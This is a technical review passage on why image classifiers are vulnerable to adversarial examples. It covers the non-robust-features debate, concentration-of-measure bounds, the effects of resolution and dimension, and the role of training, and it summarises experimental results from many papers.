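Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking because the network could have predicted every training label from what the pictures visibly showed. When Ilyas and colleagues changed the test labels by the same rule, the network matched only 16.2% of them, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. As a control, they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. A network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the changed ones.

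The earlier two-point drawing shows why this experiment is evidence against a purely off-manifold explanation. In the drawing, a tilted boundary creates adversarial examples along x₂, which is zero throughout the data. An attacker moves a class A point from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) and relabels it B. A new classifier trained on such points can learn from x₁, which is now paired with the wrong labels, or from x₂, which never varies in the test set, but neither helps it on the original task. The real networks did learn the original task, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

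The effect appears in medical images as well as everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version of the experiment on five sets of medical images, and every network did well above chance. Class-averaged accuracy was 59.24% on the pathology set PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

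People may also be able to see more in these perturbations than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image. This reduced the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog.

### The dispute over bugs and features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports several successful replications and no failed ones. The commenters mostly disputed how to interpret the experiments.

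Robust features might have leaked into the random-label images. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each new label restores a small correlation, which a network might learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features alone. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-label images, and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule images. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result, and perhaps part of the medical results, which also used random labels, but it does not explain the fixed-rule result.

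Eric Wallace, another commenter, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as an existing model's mistakes. This suggests that the new network may only be copying the existing model. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the new network can copy useful behaviour only if the perturbations contain useful features.

Goh also found a flaw in the formal definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), he mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one to get a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. In the two-point drawing, x₁ + 10x₂ is such a mixture. It equals x₁ on all the data, and a step of 0.2 along x₂ reverses its sign, but the data contain no fragile pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran similarly calls the definition vacuous because every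 distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition needs work, but pointed out that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-rule result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

Nakkiran's main objection was a new kind of adversarial example. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f looks for a perturbed image x′ that makes the cost L(f, x′, t) small, where t is the wrong class the attacker wants. Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data and made small the sum

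L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

The added term keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label y, so the attack has to exploit a weakness specific to f. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack still fooled f 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the attempts fooled a newly trained network into predicting the same wrong class, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

A new network also learned nothing useful from these examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the correct test labels and 75.9% on the labels shifted by the rule. With ordinary adversarial examples, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%. This result is weaker than the original, because the visible content influenced the network more than the perturbations did, but 23.7% is still well above chance. Nakkiran concluded that ordinary attacks find features, but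 that bugs, meaning faults of a particular network, are also abundant.

Nakkiran also devised a dataset with no fragile features in any reasonable sense. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then fooled it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability came from the wrong labels and from training long enough to memorise them.

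Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed that useful but fragile features exist, so networks would remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also thought the results supported their explanation of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer to other networks were the same ones that a new network could not learn the task from. Their reply holds up, but in it they concede that some adversarial examples do not depend on fragile features. They also left open how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of example.

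### Measuring the two kinds

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a way to count them. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starting weights. If an adversarial example changes a feature that such networks generally learn, it should change the answers of these four as well. If it exploits a bug in the attacked network, they should hardly react. The score is

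JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ.

Here F is the average output of the four networks, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between unmodified images of the original class and of the attacker's class. A score near 1 means the four networks respond as if someone had swapped the image for one of the attacker's class. A score near 0 indicates an "adversarial bug". The scale is continuous, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and the researchers report three cut-offs. The table covers only successful attacks on ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

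| Training | ℓ∞ limit | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
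| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

With the loosest cut-off, about two-thirds of the successful attacks on the standard network are bugs at a limit of 1/255, but almost none are at the usual limit of 8/255. The result at 8/255 supports Ilyas and colleagues' view of the attacks that researchers normally run. Bugs still exist at that limit, since Nakkiran found them for nearly every image by searching for them. An ordinary attack with a larger limit keeps lowering its loss after it has fooled the network, and changing shared features is an effective way to lower it.

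Two checks suggest that the score reflects real differences. Networks trained on relabelled bugs scored only 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule. The researchers also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images slightly, as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples then kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while the bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

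The training procedure affects bugs and features differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss, cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

The same measure casts doubt on "robust datasets", whose images are rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. When the researchers gave a network standard training on such a dataset and attacked it at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most appear to have used non-robust features that the rebuilding should have removed. They attribute this to entanglement, the subject of *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), in which a robust feature can consist of many non-robust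 ones and a new network can learn those without learning the robust feature. In their view, features are "not uniquely defined by the task" but depend on how a network processes its input.

The score is limited because the four comparison networks have the same architecture, training procedure and dataset as the attacked network. A weakness that all such networks develop because of their design would therefore count as a feature of the data.

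### What the data supply and what training selects

On this view, the dataset contains fragile features, and models learn them because standard training selects features only by how well they predict the label. In their Distill reply, Ilyas and colleagues denied claiming that vulnerability comes purely from the dataset, and acknowledged that only some architectures may be able to learn the features responsible.

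Ilyas and colleagues also describe vulnerability as a mismatch between the data and a human idea of similarity. When two normally distributed classes have the same covariance, standard training produces a classifier that weighs a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction, so a tiny step can have a large effect where they vary little. The ℓ2 limit that people place on an attacker's changes treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. Vulnerability in this example therefore depends on both the shape of the data and the choice of limit.

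Whether training can produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust depends on the data distribution. In the many-weak-features example, no classifier is both 99% accurate and robust, so the trade-off comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example with similar fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds this classifier but standard training does not, so the vulnerability in that case comes from the training objective.

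Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy on medical images by 2 to 12 percentage points, which suggests that the fragile features it suppresses are useful, though a better method might lower accuracy less. When the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, the adversarially trained networks did better than the standard ones on four of the five datasets. On PathMNIST, they scored 45.78%, against 24.89% for standard training. The fragile features were therefore useful mainly on images like those in the training set.

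Changing the training objective can also make non-robust features much less useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from networks trained on labels and tested whether three self-supervised methods, which do not use labels, could learn from them. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features preserved 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on the original images, while robust features preserved 79%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts tied to a way of learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the features came from label-trained networks, but it shows that a feature's usefulness depends on the learner as well as the data.

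*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unmodified photographs. Across three architectures, between 4.3% and 5.0% of ImageNet validation images fooled a standard network but not its adversarially trained counterpart. Removing fine detail from these images led the standard ResNet-50 to classify 31.8% of them correctly, so fragile features can mislead a network even without an attacker. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since any two networks differ on some images. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of others replaced them. The researchers therefore attribute the problem to the combination of model and data rather than to a fixed set of bad images.

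## The view that the shape of the data distribution limits every classifier

In the many-weak-features example, the data distribution rules out a classifier that is both 99% accurate and robust. Several theorems from 2018 show that similar limits hold for much broader families of distributions. These limits apply to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training, so if photographs met the theorems' assumptions, no change to the model could remove adversarial examples. Most of the debate is about whether photographs meet those assumptions.

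### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. Suppose someone paints half of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, the painted half and everything within a distance of 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, they make up all but about one part in 70 million. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, a typical one is about 0.018 from zero. Almost every point therefore lies close to the equator, which is the boundary of the painted half.

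Painting a less tidy half would leave even fewer points far from the paint. According to the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a half-sphere has the smallest neighbourhood of all regions that cover half the surface. In n dimensions, the share of the surface more than ε away from any such region is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

If a classifier gives at least half the space labels other than "cat", almost all of the cat region is a short step from another label. The architecture is irrelevant, because the inequality holds for regions of any shape. But the argument requires the data to cover the space fairly evenly. If real pictures of cats occupy only a tiny part of the cat region, they could all be in the part that is far from any other label.

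### Spheres and smooth generators

In the simplest setting, the points of one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and those of the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along the spheres still found mistakes, so these adversarial examples were on the data manifold, unlike those in the two-point drawing. The mistakes were at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

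Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a small, fixed share of the inner sphere, most points on that sphere must be close to a misclassified point. For a model with accuracy p on the sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for a 99% accurate model, and doubling it requires an error rate below two in a million. They trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and all came close to the limit for their error rate.

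This limit does not apply to a model that makes no mistakes, such as one whose decision boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, which separates the two classes perfectly. But training can still cause adversarial vulnerability here. One of the three designs, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data but not from a million points. When Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect boundary, further training created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, which they attribute to a training objective that does not directly track accuracy.

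The limit is also far from explaining the vulnerability of networks trained on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of MNIST images but was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified fewer images, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were an average distance of only 1.3 away.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, obtained a limit that also applies to perfect classifiers, because it uses the prediction-change definition. They assume that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L. If no class has more than half the probability, a random image has a differently labelled image within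 a distance η with probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical ℓ2 norm is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of that norm when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

The result applies to human vision as well as to networks. If a smooth generator with very many dimensions produced natural images, tiny changes would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest that no such generator can describe natural images if people really are robust to small changes.

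They also derive a result about transfer between classifiers from the same assumptions. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, and every class is small enough, the probability that a single perturbation changes both answers is at least the figure above minus 2δ. For η = 2L and δ = 5%, this lower bound is 73%. The two classifiers need not have similar architectures. However, the theorem guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists, and an attack on one model might find a different one.

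To compare the limit with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10. By their estimate, a change of at most 10% of an image's norm is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of 0.02% was enough to fool a standard Wide ResNet, and 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained one. The limit would therefore allow a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, so it accounts for little of either network's vulnerability.

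When the attacker could use only images that the generator can produce, the standard network's figure rose from 0.02% to 0.59%. Most of its fragility therefore involved images that the generator cannot produce, and the data distribution does not make that part unavoidable. Fawzi and colleagues prove this with a classifier that replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then applies the original classifier to the replacement. The new classifier withstands arbitrary changes at least half as large as those the original withstands when the attacker is limited to the generator's images.

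### A bound for images in the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, make no assumption about a generator. They assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that images are points in a unit cube with n dimensions. Each class must have a probability density over the cube, and the density of class i must never exceed some finite number U. The classifier must label every point in the cube and give class i no more than half of the volume. Then a random image of class i is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

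1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a typing error and took the correct version from the proof.

The smallest possible value of U is 1, which occurs when the class consists of uniform static. With U = 1 and ε = 2, exp(−4π) is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 4π gives a failure term of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so at most about one image in 3.6 million could be safe. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 distance of 2 is about 0.036 per pixel value, or 9 of the 255 steps of brightness. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10 and the result would be almost as strong.

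Once U exceeds about 3.6 million, however, the failure term is greater than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 2. In 3,072 dimensions, narrowing the range of every pixel by half a percent is enough to pass that threshold. If the images of a class evenly fill a cube with sides of 0.995 instead of 1, the cube's volume is 0.995³⁰⁷², so U is about 4.9 million.

A larger ε can make up for a larger U, but the perturbations soon become too large to be interesting. For a class that fills a cube with sides of 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube.

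The theorem is even less informative about the ℓ∞ limits that researchers usually set. The formula is the same, except that ε is the largest change to any pixel value. When ε is 8/255, the failure term is about 5 even if U is 1. A sharper version is useful when a class occupies a very small share of the cube, but Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions come close to the original formula, so a better proof would not improve it much in general.

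Shafahi and colleagues discuss several cases in which their theorem might not guarantee adversarial examples. If images lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the cube, the density is infinite. Adding a little noise to every pixel would make it finite, though not necessarily small. A classifier could also answer "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured.

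### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what a data distribution must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They define a property that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call localization. Pal and colleagues' own word is "concentration", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. A class is localized, with parameters ε and δ, if some region S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most

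C · exp(−nε),

where C is a constant. Nearly all the images of such a class fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Localization is necessary for robustness. If a classifier's error rate under ℓ2 perturbations of up to ε is at most δ, then at least one class must be localized with the same ε and δ. If K classes are equally common, all of them must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ. An image safe from these perturbations must lie more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, so nearly all the probability of the class must fit into what remains of that region after a layer ε thick is removed from its surface. Little volume remains, because a high-dimensional region has almost all its volume near its surface. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its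 volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Localization is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a region S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. There is then a classifier whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns the label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where these enlarged regions overlap.

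One of their examples is a localized class for which Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere, which has the same form as the one for the cube, guarantees nothing. On a sphere of radius 1, the distances of class 1 points from a point P are evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 rises without limit towards P, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that class. A flat boundary separates the classes, and an attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only a tenth of class 1 across it. In high dimensions, the attacker can push almost none of class 2 across.

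Pal and colleagues believe that natural images are localized too. People recognise objects reliably despite small changes to a picture, and some defences have proofs of partial robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If robust classifiers exist for these images, the images must be localized. This is a good reason to doubt that the impossibility theorems apply to photographs, but it does not prove that photographs meet the stronger condition, in which classes are well separated. The theorem also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier, so training on a finite dataset with a standard optimiser might still fail to find it.

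Other researchers estimated the limit from the images themselves. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) calculated how robust a classifier for MNIST or CIFAR-10 could be if concentration of measure were the only obstacle. In most settings, the best existing models fell far short of that limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best possible classifier could have an error rate under attack as low as 6.3%, compared with 26.29% for the top entry on RobustBench. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these benchmarks. However, its ideal classifier is built from the true labels, and it is unclear whether any learner could find it from examples.

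### Resolution and the number of dimensions

Higher-resolution images are not necessarily easier to attack, though people often suppose they are because they have more dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues consider MNIST images enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every classifier becomes exactly b times as long in ℓ2 norm, as do the images, so the limit does not change relative to the image's norm. The proof is short because anyone can enlarge a small image, or average the blocks of a large one, and pass the result to a classifier built for the other size.

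Networks with standard training nevertheless became much easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, withstanding perturbations twice as large each time the image width doubled. Shafahi and colleagues therefore blame "the weakness of the training process" for the standard networks' decline.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest this is because CIFAR-10 classes are more varied and therefore have a lower maximum density U, but they did not measure U, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

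Enlarging an image by repeating pixels adds no detail, so it is a poor model of a sharper photograph. The June 2026 resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is more realistic because they shrank detailed images instead. They used images of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30) and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to identify the generator, at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, giving 192 networks: standard training, adversarial training, and two kinds of image clean-up before classification.

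They first measured how localized the classes were. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with its sides along the principal components, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A class with a higher λ is more localized. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide to 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide, which means the typical side of the box (its geometric mean) shrank from about 0.45 to about 0.05. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

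These estimates are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers produced at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. A more varied collection might fill a larger box, but λ would have to be far smaller for the bound to be useful for the unit cube. A class in such a box has a maximum density of at least exp(λn), so the bound guarantees anything only if the mean squared change per pixel value is at least roughly λ/π, which for λ = 0.80 means changing a typical pixel value by half its full range.

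The classes became more localized, but the images became easier to attack. For each network, the researchers found the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure and the total ℓ2 distance it implies for the most robust network at each size.

| Image set | Mean squared change, 64 pixels wide | Mean squared change, 400 pixels wide | ℓ2 distance, 64 pixels wide | ℓ2 distance, 400 pixels wide |
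|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 23 for ResynthDB. The total distance rose, so attacks became easier only in the sense that each pixel had to change less, but this is still a loss of robustness. If the larger images had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the limit on the total distance in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would have grown 6.25 times. The measured distances grew only 1.3 to 2.7 times.

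Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability, but that existing theorems cannot explain why, because real classes don't meet the theorems' assumptions. They leave the cause open. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of geometry from that of architecture, because it changes the data and the network's input size together. It also tests only 16 networks at each input size, which is not enough to establish a limit on every classifier, including designs nobody has tried.

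Theorems about particular kinds of network need weaker assumptions about the data. For instance, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies concentration of measure to convolutional networks with random weights. For trained networks, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, offer an explanation that fits the resolution results well. An image's ambient dimension D is its number of pixel values, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. Using three methods, they estimated that d is between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10.

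Their theorem covers two-layer networks given standard training until convergence. The data form several clusters. Each cluster varies in d directions and has its own small random shift, which extends into all D dimensions. Each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, so they include parts of these shifts that point off the manifold. Within a cluster, the shift is the same for every training input, so the off-manifold weights only add a harmless constant to the neuron's input. An attacker who moves an image in those directions changes that constant and can reverse the network's answer.

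As the gap D − d between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows, the ℓ∞ size of a sufficient off-manifold perturbation shrinks towards zero, while its ℓ2 size levels off, because the attacker spreads roughly the same total change over more pixels. Haldar and colleagues also found this pattern in real images. They trained ResNet18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed (from about 29 to 31 by one method), while the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those for larger images were easier to fool under the same ℓ∞ limit.

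Haldar and colleagues call the dimension gap the root cause of imperceptible attacks, but another of their experiments shows why it cannot be the whole cause. They added a plain grey border to MNIST images, which increases D but does not change the distances between images. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. Yet a classifier that cropped off the border would be as robust as one trained on the original images, because changes to the border would not affect its output. The border does not lower the limit for every classifier, so the extra vulnerability must come from what the network learns to do with the added pixels.

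## The view that the model and its training create the vulnerability

People who blame the model think much adversarial vulnerability resembles that of the networks trained on bordered MNIST images. They think the data allow a robust classifier, but training finds a fragile one, or the network stores what it has learned in a fragile way. They mostly blame training or internal representation rather than architecture itself, and the mechanisms they propose also require the data to have certain properties.

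### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total then changes by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

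where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. If ε is 8/255 and every weight has size 0.05, the total changes by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only ε · m · √n, or about 0.09. This is why a model can withstand random static but fail when an attacker coordinates equally small changes.

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers often build them from units that are linear over wide ranges, because such units are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same sum to hold approximately for deep networks. They also thought networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, which would explain why the networks fail on the same images.

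Linearity is no longer a sufficient explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they recompute the slope after each of many small steps than when they take a single step, so the curvature of the network's function must matter too. The sum also leaves out the score the attacker has to overcome. If two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel value, a linear model with equal weights of size m across n pixels scores each class 0.25 · m · n from the boundary. The attack's effect grows with n at the same rate, so adding pixels doesn't make the model more vulnerable. Tiny changes are dangerous only if the classes also differ by small amounts in most pixels, which is a property of the data.

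### Slow learning where the data hardly vary

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the optimiser. They argue that training usually stops before a network has properly learned the features that vary least. They use "off-manifold" for any direction in which the data vary little, including directions that help distinguish the classes.

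Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Most birds have longer wings than most insects, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects. Beaks separate the two groups completely. Let x₁ be a measure of wing length that runs from −1 to 9 for birds and from −9 to 1 for insects, and let x₂ be 1 for an animal with a beak and −1 for one without. A classifier that labels an animal a bird whenever x₁ + 1.1x₂ is positive classifies every animal correctly, but with a margin of only 0.07. A classifier that uses x₂ alone is also always correct, with a margin of 1. Training should eventually give x₂ much more weight, but this may take a very long time.

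The delay arises because gradient descent uses one step size for all directions. The loss curves most sharply in the directions where the data vary most, and a large step would overshoot there. If the variance in such a direction is σ∥², the step size can't be much more than 1/σ∥². In a direction with a smaller variance σ⊥², the loss is flatter and the same step is far too short. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step removes only a fraction

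(σ⊥ / σ∥)²

of the remaining error in that direction. If σ⊥ is a tenth of σ∥, each step removes 1% of the error, and removing 90% takes about 230 steps. If σ⊥ is a hundredth of σ∥, it takes about 23,000. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

Haldar and colleagues derive a similar rate for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They prove that a number of steps proportional to (σ∥/σ⊥)² is enough, but not that this many are needed.

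Slow learning does little harm if the classes are separable on the manifold. If birds had wing lengths from 1 to 9 and insects from −9 to −1, a classifier that had learned only x₁ would already have a margin of 1. When the classes overlap slightly, training quickly reduces the loss to a low level that depends on the size of the overlap. Accuracy is then nearly perfect and training appears finished, but further improvement depends on the slowly learned direction.

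More training helps only if the low-variance feature separates the classes by more than an attacker can change it. If the beak measurement were 0.01 for birds and −0.01 for insects, no boundary that classified every animal correctly could have a margin above 0.01. The beak would be a useful but non-robust feature, and learning it fully would not make the classifier robust.

#### Robustness from longer training

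In an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on convolutional networks without adversarial training. They trained each network on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes and accuracy on clean images hardly changed afterwards, but measured robust accuracy kept rising.

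Robust accuracy rose much faster when they added KFAC, an approximate second-order method. Second-order methods estimate the curvature of the loss and take longer steps where it is flat. With KFAC and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. They cite 3.5% for an MNIST network after standard training. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 4,000 passes with the first-order optimiser Adam alone and measured about 60% at 8/255. This compared with 0% for standard training and 47.04% for adversarial training in earlier work.

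The theory also suggests why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training images spreads them out in every direction, including directions in which they hardly varied before. This raises σ⊥ relative to σ∥, so gradient descent learns those directions sooner.

The 60% figure for CIFAR-10 is doubtful, however, because the attack was weak, with only four steps that each moved pixel values by 2/255. Earlier papers, starting with *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024), had already reported robustness that appears late in standard training. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, December 2026) repeated those experiments and found that most of the apparent robustness came from attacks that had stopped working.

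Numerical rounding is one reason an attack can fail to find a nearby adversarial example. The usual training loss takes the exponential of the difference between each class's score and the highest score. Very long training keeps pushing the scores apart. Once the differences exceed about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponentials to zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to the image also becomes zero. An attack that follows the slope then has no direction to move in.

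Van den Beemt and colleagues solved this by scaling the scores down before each attack so that no two differed by more than 20. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 for a million updates. The networks appeared robust under the original attack, but the rescaled attack left practically no robust accuracy. A strong standard set of attacks had the same effect when it used a different loss function. On a small MNIST network, storing numbers with 64 bits instead of 32 made the late robustness disappear.

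They did not test Haldar and colleagues' networks, and their limit of 0.06 was nearly twice 8/255. But both groups trained networks for a very long time with the Adam optimiser and the same type of loss, and both used the same basic attack. The CIFAR-10 result therefore needs a stronger test before it can count as evidence that longer training makes networks robust.

Some of the robustness that appears late in training may be real when perturbations are limited to a small size. Van den Beemt and colleagues found that a little of it remained under the stronger attacks in their MNIST experiments. They suggest that even these attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, or that unstable training had switched off many of the network's units and left a simpler function.

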